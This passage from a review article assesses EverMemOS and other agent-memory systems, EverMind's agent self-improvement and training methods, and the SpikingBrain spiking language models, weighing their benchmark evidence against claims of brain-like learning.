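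| System | LoCoMo, GPT-4o-mini | LoCoMo, GPT-4.1-mini | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 86.76 | 93.05 | 83.00 |
| Zep | 81.06 | 85.22 | 63.80 |
| MemOS | 75.87 | 80.76 | 77.80 |
| MemU | 61.15 | 66.67 | 38.40 |
| Mem0 | 61.00 | 64.20 | 66.40 |
| MemoryOS | 54.70 | 60.11 | – |

EverMemOS's lead was largest when an answer depended on several pieces of evidence or on information that had changed. It scored 89.74% on LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, against about 74% for the best rivals. On the same benchmark, it only tied with MemOS on reasoning about time and did slightly worse on users' preferences.

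The comparison is not perfectly controlled. The team copied the rivals' LongMemEval scores from a leaderboard run by the makers of MemOS because it could not run all the systems reliably on such long inputs. On LoCoMo, most rivals built their memories with their own default models, and a shared model was used only for the final answers. Scores from different papers are even harder to compare. *Uni-Mem* (2026) found that changing the judging model's instructions moved the LoCoMo scores of two other systems by more than nine points, which is more than EverMemOS's lead over Zep.

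The team removed parts of the system in turn to see which mattered. Accuracy fell without the MemScenes, fell further when the system had to search the raw dialogue instead of MemCells, and collapsed without any external memory. A separate test, run without MemScenes, compared ways of dividing the conversation. EverMemOS scored 89.16% on LoCoMo when it divided the dialogue by topic and 88.05% when it cut it every ten messages, so dividing a conversation into episodes, as people are thought to do with experience, added about one point. The themes mattered more on this benchmark, adding nearly four points to bring the full system to 93.05%. Even the version that cut the dialogue every ten messages beat Zep's 85.22% by nearly three points, probably because of the rewriting of the dialogue and the quality of the search.

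On LongMemEval, EverMemOS did less consolidation than the term suggests. It grouped 54,755 MemCells by theme into 40,138 MemScenes, an average of 1.36 per scene, so at least 63% of the scenes contained only one memory.

The evidence for the user profile is better. On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers, EverMemOS scored 43.93% with the retrieved accounts alone, 48.30% with the profile alone and 53.25% with both. A summary of what someone is like evidently adds information that a search for individual events misses. However, the team did not test a profile written directly from the conversation, so the gain may not depend on grouping memories into themes first.

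The two main benchmarks are a poor test of a case like Maya's. The team left the profile and foresight out of both evaluations because the questions do not require them, and illustrated these features with selected conversations instead. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) is a closer test. It continues a dialogue without indicating that memory is involved, and it accepts any reply consistent with a constraint implied earlier.

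Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only text conversations, that their system adds delay and cost, and that existing benchmarks cannot isolate its performance over very long timelines. EverMemOS used 19.69 million tokens on the ten LoCoMo dialogues: 9.42 million to build its memories and 10.27 million to search them and answer the questions. Each dialogue is about 9,000 tokens long, according to the paper, so sending the full dialogue with every question would have taken about 14 million tokens, not counting the answers. An external memory makes more economic sense for histories too long to send with every question.

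### Independent comparisons

Later work by other groups makes the results look less exceptional. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) compared memory systems, including EverMemOS and MemOS, with simple retrieval and concluded in its subtitle that "Naive RAG Is Stronger Than We Thought". *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) compared a different set of memory systems on LongMemEval. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of them scored 65.6%, while the model alone, given the whole history, scored 66.6%.

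EverMemOS also no longer has the highest benchmark scores. By August 2026, *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) had reported 95.60% on LongMemEval and 93.60% on LoCoMo, and described both tests as nearly saturated. The systems used different language models, so the gap on LongMemEval doesn't measure memory quality alone.

Programming is a harder test of whether stored experience helps an agent work. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent solve earlier tasks from a software project, saved its experience in a memory system, and then gave it a new task from the same project. The agent solved 73 of 150 tasks with EverMemOS, 70 with its successor, EverOS, and 75 with a basic text search of past work. Without any memory, it averaged just under 72 over three runs. The differences are too small to rank the systems, particularly as each memory system had only one run, but they show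 no clear benefit from EverMemOS in a field it was not designed for.

In fuller tests of five other systems, the same researchers found that memories sometimes made an agent fail at tasks it could otherwise complete, mainly because the agent reused old information without checking that it still applied. Agents given the complete record of earlier work needed far fewer steps than agents given compressed memories, which tended to leave out essential details of how the work had been done.

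### Whether this is learning

The evidence suggests that EverMemOS is a well-engineered system for storing and finding text, but it gives little support to the brain analogy. Dividing experience into episodes, one of the most distinctively brain-like steps, added only about a point to benchmark scores. Consolidation helped more on LoCoMo but went largely unused on LongMemEval. Software with no connection to neuroscience routinely searches text by keyword and by meaning, and groups similar texts. The analogy may have helped the developers find a good design, but benchmark scores cannot show that the design works because it resembles a brain.

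EverMemOS meets Chen's demand for lasting memory in the sense that it keeps information from one conversation to the next. His demand for learning is stricter. Maya's assistant, like an agent that keeps notes, can look up her allergy but has not become any better at choosing restaurants.

EverMemOS also only partly implements forgetting. It loses detail when it rewrites a conversation, and it ignores foresight that has expired. But Chen wanted limited space to push a system towards general theories. Hiding an alcohol ban after 31 March is useful, but it requires only a date and produces no general idea about Maya or anyone else.

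EverMind's next major memory paper, which Chen Tianqiao co-authored, integrates memory more closely with the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MSA*, argue that external storage is inherently limited because developers cannot train the search and the model together, a criticism that applies to EverMemOS. They also reject storing new facts in the model's parameters, since new training can overwrite old knowledge. Their method, Memory Sparse Attention, converts each document in advance into the internal numbers that a transformer uses to compare pieces of text, and averages these over blocks of 64 tokens. For each question, a trained component selects the 16 most relevant documents, and the model works with their compressed versions.

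Performance fell by less than 9% as the stored text grew from 16,000 to 100 million tokens. On nine sets of questions, a model with 4 billion parameters averaged 3.76 out of 5, against 3.37 for the best conventional retrieval system built on the same model. The model needed the original text of the chosen documents as well as the compressed memory. When the team stopped loading that text, an earlier version's average on four of the sets fell from 3.69 to 2.33.

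Training changed the model's parameters to teach it how to find and use documents in general, but adding a document afterwards does not change the parameters. The method also departs from Chen's praise of forgetting, since its main attraction is that it can keep almost everything. Designs that compress earlier text into a fixed amount of space, as SpikingBrain does, come closer to the pressure he described, although the paper treats their loss of detail as a defect.

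### Agents that improve through experience

EverMind's work in the second half of 2026 turned to agents that get better at tasks through experience. The clearest example is the system in *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which leaves the language model unchanged and rewrites its harness, the instructions, tools and control software around it. One agent studies another's failures, proposes a repair and tests it. A repair can be kept only if it ran during the test and the improvement was too large to put down to chance. The agents often failed because the model used up its allowance for reasoning and returned nothing. One successful repair detected this and switched off extended reasoning for the next attempt.

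On tasks that neither agent had seen during this process, success rates rose by 5.1 to 15.4 percentage points across seven benchmarks. The smallest gain, on repairing software, came from only 26 test tasks and could be due to chance. The other six are good evidence that an agent can turn its own failures into lasting improvements without changing its parameters. However, the second agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the one it was repairing, so part of the improvement may come from Claude's existing knowledge. EverMind has since built the method into *Raven* (2026), a framework for combining agents, again without changing the underlying model.

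In *SkillCorpus*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a library of instructions based on other people's experience, rather than letting them learn from their own work. They collected about 821,000 public files of instructions for AI agents and kept 96,401 after removing duplicates and unsafe or poor files. Access to the library raised success on one benchmark by an average of 7.5 points.

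EverMind also has a method that changes the model's parameters. In *DASH*, Hou, Tang and colleagues (2026) train a model on mathematics problems by using it as both student and teacher. The student is given only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher, which is also given a reference solution, computes next-token probabilities at each point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

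The usual version of this method gives the disagreement at every token equal weight. DASH works backwards through the answer and calculates A_t = r_t + λ_t A_{t+1}, where r_t is the disagreement at token t and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of A_t. Because λ_t is small when r_t is above average, a large disagreement reduces the weight of the tokens that follow it. DASH's average scores on three mathematics competitions were 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than the usual version's, depending on model size. The team used results on those same competitions to choose the best saved version of each model. This probably makes the absolute scores too high, but the team did the same for both methods.

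DASH makes a model more skilled, which EverMemOS cannot do. But the model learns from 29,434 problems with known solutions before deployment. A scientist's assistant would have to learn from its own work, where nobody has a reference solution to show the teacher.

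## Spiking networks: the Spiking Intelligence Lab and SpikingBrain

EverMind's systems store experience, but they run on ordinary language models, which do nothing between requests. Chen wants AI to have neural dynamics, meaning self-sustaining activity like the brain's, and the Chen Institute set up the Spiking Intelligence Lab to work on this. Chrissy Luo announced the lab in Shanghai on 13 December 2025, at a forum on brain-computer interfaces. It is a non-profit research institution, according to Pandaily's *Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute Establishes Spiking Intelligence Lab* (2025). Li Guoqi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads the lab. He specialises in networks that signal in brief pulses, or spikes.

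The lab plans to build large models whose units communicate by spikes, with information carried partly in the timing of the spikes. It also wants to imitate dendrites, the branching fibres through which a neuron receives its signals. The goal is a "whole-brain architecture" that combines perception, memory and reasoning.

Until then the institute had mostly funded outside laboratories, such as those at Caltech and the Shanghai hospitals. The new lab recruits its own scientists and chooses its own research directions. It is the institute's first research body to do so, according to TMTPost's *Tianqiao & Chrissy Chen Institute Launches Spiking Intelligence Lab*, although an internal AI team had already built OMNE. The institute hopes that running the lab itself will help turn ideas into working technology faster.

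At the launch, Li called neural dynamics a key capability of discoverative intelligence, but he named low energy use as its benefit. A model could save energy without having the continuous activity that Chen wants.

### A neuron that leaks

A unit in a conventional network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number. In the simplest designs it keeps nothing afterwards, whereas a spiking neuron stores charge. In the most common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the stored charge shrinks a little at every step, new input adds to it, and the neuron sends a spike if the total reaches a threshold.

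Suppose a neuron keeps half its charge at each step, receives an input of 0.6 each time and fires when its charge reaches 1. Its charge is 0.6 after the first step, 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 after the second and 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05 after the third, so it fires. It then subtracts the threshold, which leaves 0.05, and starts accumulating charge again. Between spikes the rule is v_t = λv_{t−1} + x_t, where v is the charge, x is the input and λ is the share of its charge that the neuron keeps, here 0.5.

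With this leak, a steady input of 0.4 would never make the neuron fire, because the charge would level off at 0.8. The leak also means that two inputs have more effect when they arrive close together in time than when they arrive far apart. If all input stops, the charge halves at every step and the neuron stays silent. Lasting activity therefore needs continuing input, or neurons that keep exciting one another.

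Spiking networks could save energy because a spike is all or nothing. The receiving neuron can add the weight of the connection, which takes less circuitry than multiplying by it, and it does no work for neurons that stay silent. The share of signals that are zero is called sparsity, and the higher it is, the more work can be skipped. GPUs gain little from this because they process numbers in large blocks, and multiplying by zero normally takes them as long as multiplying by any other number. To save energy, a spiking network needs a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits work only when a spike arrives. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge in *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026) that such chips are not yet widely available.

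### Converting a transformer

SpikingBrain is a family of language models from Li's team, which released version 1.0 in September 2025 and version 2.0 in April 2026. The team built both versions by altering trained transformers from the Chinese Qwen family. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and produced one model of the same size and another with 76 billion. They trained these on about 150 billion further tokens, roughly 2% of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. They used hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, partly to show that large models do not require Nvidia's chips.

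The most important change was to attention, the transformer's way of comparing pieces of text, called tokens. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label; a value, which holds the content; and a query, which represents the information to look for in earlier tokens. Standard attention compares the current token's query with every earlier key, so long texts require a lot of computation.

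Linear attention keeps a fixed-size table of numbers, S. Each token adds the product of its key and value to the table, S_t = S_{t−1} + k_tᵀv_t, and the model reads the table by multiplying it by the query, o_t = q_tS_t. The millionth token takes no more work to process than the tenth. But all the tokens share the same space, so exact details from far back are harder to recover. In the smaller version 1.0 model, half the layers use linear attention and the other half attend only to the most recent 4,000 or so tokens.

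Version 2.0 is meant to lose less detail. In 26 of its 36 layers, the table has several partitions and each token changes only some of them, so the model can store more without much more computation. Nine layers use block attention. They average the keys in each block of text, compare the query with these averages, and then apply standard attention only to the best-matching blocks. In the last stage of long-text training, they selected 12 blocks of about 4,000 tokens each, less than a tenth of the 512,000-token text. The final layer applies standard attention to the whole text.

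Pan and colleagues compare this selective memory to how the hippocampus and cortex regulate signals between them. But they used experiments rather than the brain to decide where each kind of attention should go. They replaced the original attention in one layer at a time, tested the 36 resulting models, and put block attention in the layers where the replacement harmed the model most. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, this arrangement scored 60.32 in a short trial, against 55.23 for evenly spaced layers.

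The model uses spikes in a different step, when it multiplies its internal numbers by its weights. The team rounds each internal number to a whole number and writes it in binary, with a 1 for a spike and a 0 for silence. The number 37 is 0100101 in seven binary digits, so it becomes three spikes over seven steps. For each spike, a suitable chip adds the weight, scaled by the digit's place value.

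### What version 2.0 kept and what it gained

The team converted version 2.0 from Qwen3-4B. Swapping the layers badly degraded the model's performance at first, so the team trained it to imitate the original, then trained it on long documents and examples of instructions and reasoning. This took 4,656 A100 GPU-hours, or about six days on 32 GPUs. A variant that also handles images took 1,977 GPU-hours.

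| Test | Qwen3-4B | SpikingBrain2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight tests, before instruction training | 69.58 | 66.31 |
| RULER, on texts of 32,000 tokens (one of the eight) | 62.28 | 50.87 |
| MATH, after instruction training | 72.28 | 52.32 |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after reasoning training | 76.67 | 46.67 |

The model's average score is 95% of Qwen's, but it does much worse on some tests. Pan and colleagues attribute the gap on AIME to a lack of hard examples in the training data. They may be right, since the model scored only 33.33 before further training with a stronger Qwen model as its teacher. The loss on RULER is more worrying, because the new design is meant for long texts, and a model that compresses or skips most of a text is likely to miss things in it.

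In return, the model reads long prompts much faster. Given a 4-million-token prompt and running on 32 H100 GPUs, it began its answer 10.13 times sooner than Qwen3-4B. The team measured this on existing hardware in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, without spikes, so the gain comes from the new attention. Version 1.0 had achieved a speed-up of more than 100 times at the same length because its attention needed less computation, but that attention's limited memory made it weaker on long texts. Popular AI (2026), in *SpikingBrain explained*, considers the newer paper the better guide to what the method can do, and notes that the largest tests still needed clusters of data-centre GPUs.

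The advantage shrinks with shorter texts. On eight A100 GPUs, SpikingBrain2.0 began answering a 512,000-token prompt after 15 seconds, compared with 68 for Qwen. At 128,000 tokens, it began after 3.1 seconds and Qwen after 5.0, but it then took 9.0 milliseconds to write each token, compared with Qwen's 6.3. At those speeds, Qwen would finish first on answers longer than about 700 tokens. SpikingBrain2.0 also needs less memory. It handled 10 million tokens on hardware where Qwen ran out of memory at 4 million, although it took nearly two hours to begin answering.

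Only the energy figures depend on spikes. When the team rounded the model's internal numbers for spike coding, 64.31% of the positions in the spike sequences contained no spike. The average score on eight short general tests fell by 0.69%, but none of them covered long texts or advanced mathematics. Each number takes seven steps, about 36% of which are active, so it produces 2.5 spikes on average, and 2.5 additions replace each multiplication. This can still be worthwhile, because a circuit that multiplies is larger and uses more power than one that adds.

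The team designed a circuit for the spike-based multiplication and simulated it gate by gate, using real data from the network, but has not run the model on a neuromorphic chip. At a clock speed of 500 MHz, the simulated circuit drew 317 milliwatts, 46.5% less than the 593 milliwatts drawn by a conventional circuit for 8-bit whole numbers. At 250 MHz, it drew 48.1% less power than the conventional one, and it took up 70.6% less area.

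These figures don't mean that the whole model would use half the energy. Energy is power multiplied by time, and the published comparison lists power and area but not how long each circuit takes to do the same calculation. The spiking circuit receives the binary digits one at a time, so it may well be slower. The simulation also leaves out the rest of the machine, including the main memory that would supply the model's parameters.

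### Whose model it is

Li heads the institute's lab, but the lab did not develop SpikingBrain. Version 1.0 came out three months before the lab opened. The paper on version 2.0 came out four months after, but it lists its authors under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two specialised laboratories for brain-inspired AI and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, not the Chen Institute. It also has no acknowledgements section, where researchers usually thank their funders.

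The team's known backer is the Chinese state. Li had the idea in 2023, according to *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索* (赵, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*. In 2024 his team won a place in a programme, run by the academy and the finance ministry, that gives young scientists steady funding for difficult basic research. Li said the money freed him from constantly searching for grants. The article credits both versions to the Institute of Automation and does not mention Chen or his institute.

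The lab may have been preparing its own model. In December 2025, Caixin Global reported that Chen aimed to launch an energy-efficient spiking model by February 2026. SpikingBrain2.0 fits that description and arrived two months later, but its paper doesn't connect it to Chen's plan. The lab's director has a strong record, but nearly a year after the lab's launch there is no public sign of a model released under its name.

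### Spikes without neural dynamics

SpikingBrain does little to support Chen's argument, because its neurons lack most of the behaviour that makes a spiking neuron resemble a biological one. In the paper on version 1.0, Pan and colleagues explain that the leak and the reset make large models harder and less stable to train. They therefore removed the leak, merged the time steps and calculated the number of spikes all at once. The time steps return only when a chip converts that number into a sequence of spikes, and in version 2.0 they are the digits of a binary number.

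A SpikingBrain neuron carries no charge from one token to the next, unlike the neuron in the earlier example, which fired on its third step because it still held charge from the first two. The paper on version 2.0 gives a similar reason for this simplification, calling conventional spiking neurons "poorly suited to large-scale training". The developers kept one feature of real neurons, a threshold that adapts to the strength of the input, which stops the neurons from firing constantly or not at all.

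The table in the linear attention layers does persist from token to token. Pan and colleagues compare it to human memory and to the dynamics of neurons. The comparison has some merit, because the table keeps changing as the model reads and its fixed size forces some forgetting. But it changes only when a token arrives, so between requests it is as static as the transformers that Chen criticises.

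SpikingBrain is therefore mainly a more efficient way to run a language model on long texts. The efficiency gain demonstrated on real hardware does not depend on the spikes, because developers can combine linear and block attention without them. Pan and colleagues cite earlier models that combined similar methods for efficiency.

Li wants to build neurons much more detailed than SpikingBrain's. He told *China Science Daily* that conventional AI reduces each neuron to a point, and that he hopes to turn every unit into a "small universe" with complex activity of its own. He admitted that the approach is still far from fully working. His team is building an open platform for simulating very large networks of detailed neurons, and next wants to reproduce the brain's several levels of memory. The lab's plan to imitate dendrites would also make its neurons more detailed. Simplifying the neurons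 made SpikingBrain trainable, so Li has yet to show that more complex ones can work in a large language model.

### What the leak can do

Other researchers have tested networks that keep the leak, mostly on data from sensors. In *A modality-aware benchmark reveals when spiking neural networks benefit edge sensing*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared spiking and conventional networks on 24 data sets of images, sound, motion, wireless signals and output from event cameras, which record changes in a scene rather than whole frames. When both kinds of network had the same basic design, they were similarly accurate on everything except wireless signals, where the spiking networks did clearly better. In a wider comparison on recognising hand gestures from radio reflections, the best spiking network scored 95.12% and the best conventional one 72.54%.

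Du and colleagues attribute this advantage to the leak. A leaky neuron smooths out rapid changes, which helps with wireless data because much of the noise changes faster than the useful signal from a moving body. Here the neuron's dynamics improved accuracy as well as saving energy, which is a better result for brain-inspired design than anything in SpikingBrain. But the benefit arose because the neuron suited one kind of signal, in small networks that classify sensor readings, so it gives no reason to expect that the leak would help a model form a hypothesis.

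The spiking networks cut energy use by factors ranging from 1.27 for images to 29.58 for event cameras, whose data is already sparse. But on conventional hardware they took roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times as long to respond, because they processed each input over several steps. They also used more memory on average, though the largest increases were not statistically significant.

Oh and Lee (2026) come closer to Chen's idea of a system that never stops. In *Spiking Neural Networks Incrementally Track Firing-Rate Networks*, they proved that a network of leaky neurons keeps moving towards the answer that a matching conventional network would give for the current input. At each step, it closes a fixed fraction of the gap, 1/τ, where a larger τ means a slower leak. A slower leak makes the output steadier, but also makes it lag further behind a changing input.

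If a video frame resembles the last one, the network starts near the right answer and has little left to compute. Oh and Lee tested this on object detection in driving videos, where the conventional network scored 37.9. With eight steps per frame, the spiking network scored 21.5 if it kept its charge between frames and zero if the researchers reset it each time. With enough steps, both versions reached 37.4. Networks without a leak scored below 1 when they ran continuously, because accumulated negative input could silence a neuron for a long time.

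This is good evidence that continuous activity can save work when the input is also continuous. SpikingBrain's neurons cannot make this saving, because they have no leak and start afresh with each token. Yet the spiking network's target is always the conventional network's answer, so Oh and Lee's method reaches that answer with less work but does not improve it. They also prove that when the input stays the same and the feedback between neurons is weak enough, the activity settles close to a fixed answer and wavers around it. Chen, by contrast, wants an idle system to come up with new ideas. Stronger feedback might sustain the kind of activity he has in mind, but Oh and Lee tested how accurately the network follows an input and did not look for such activity.
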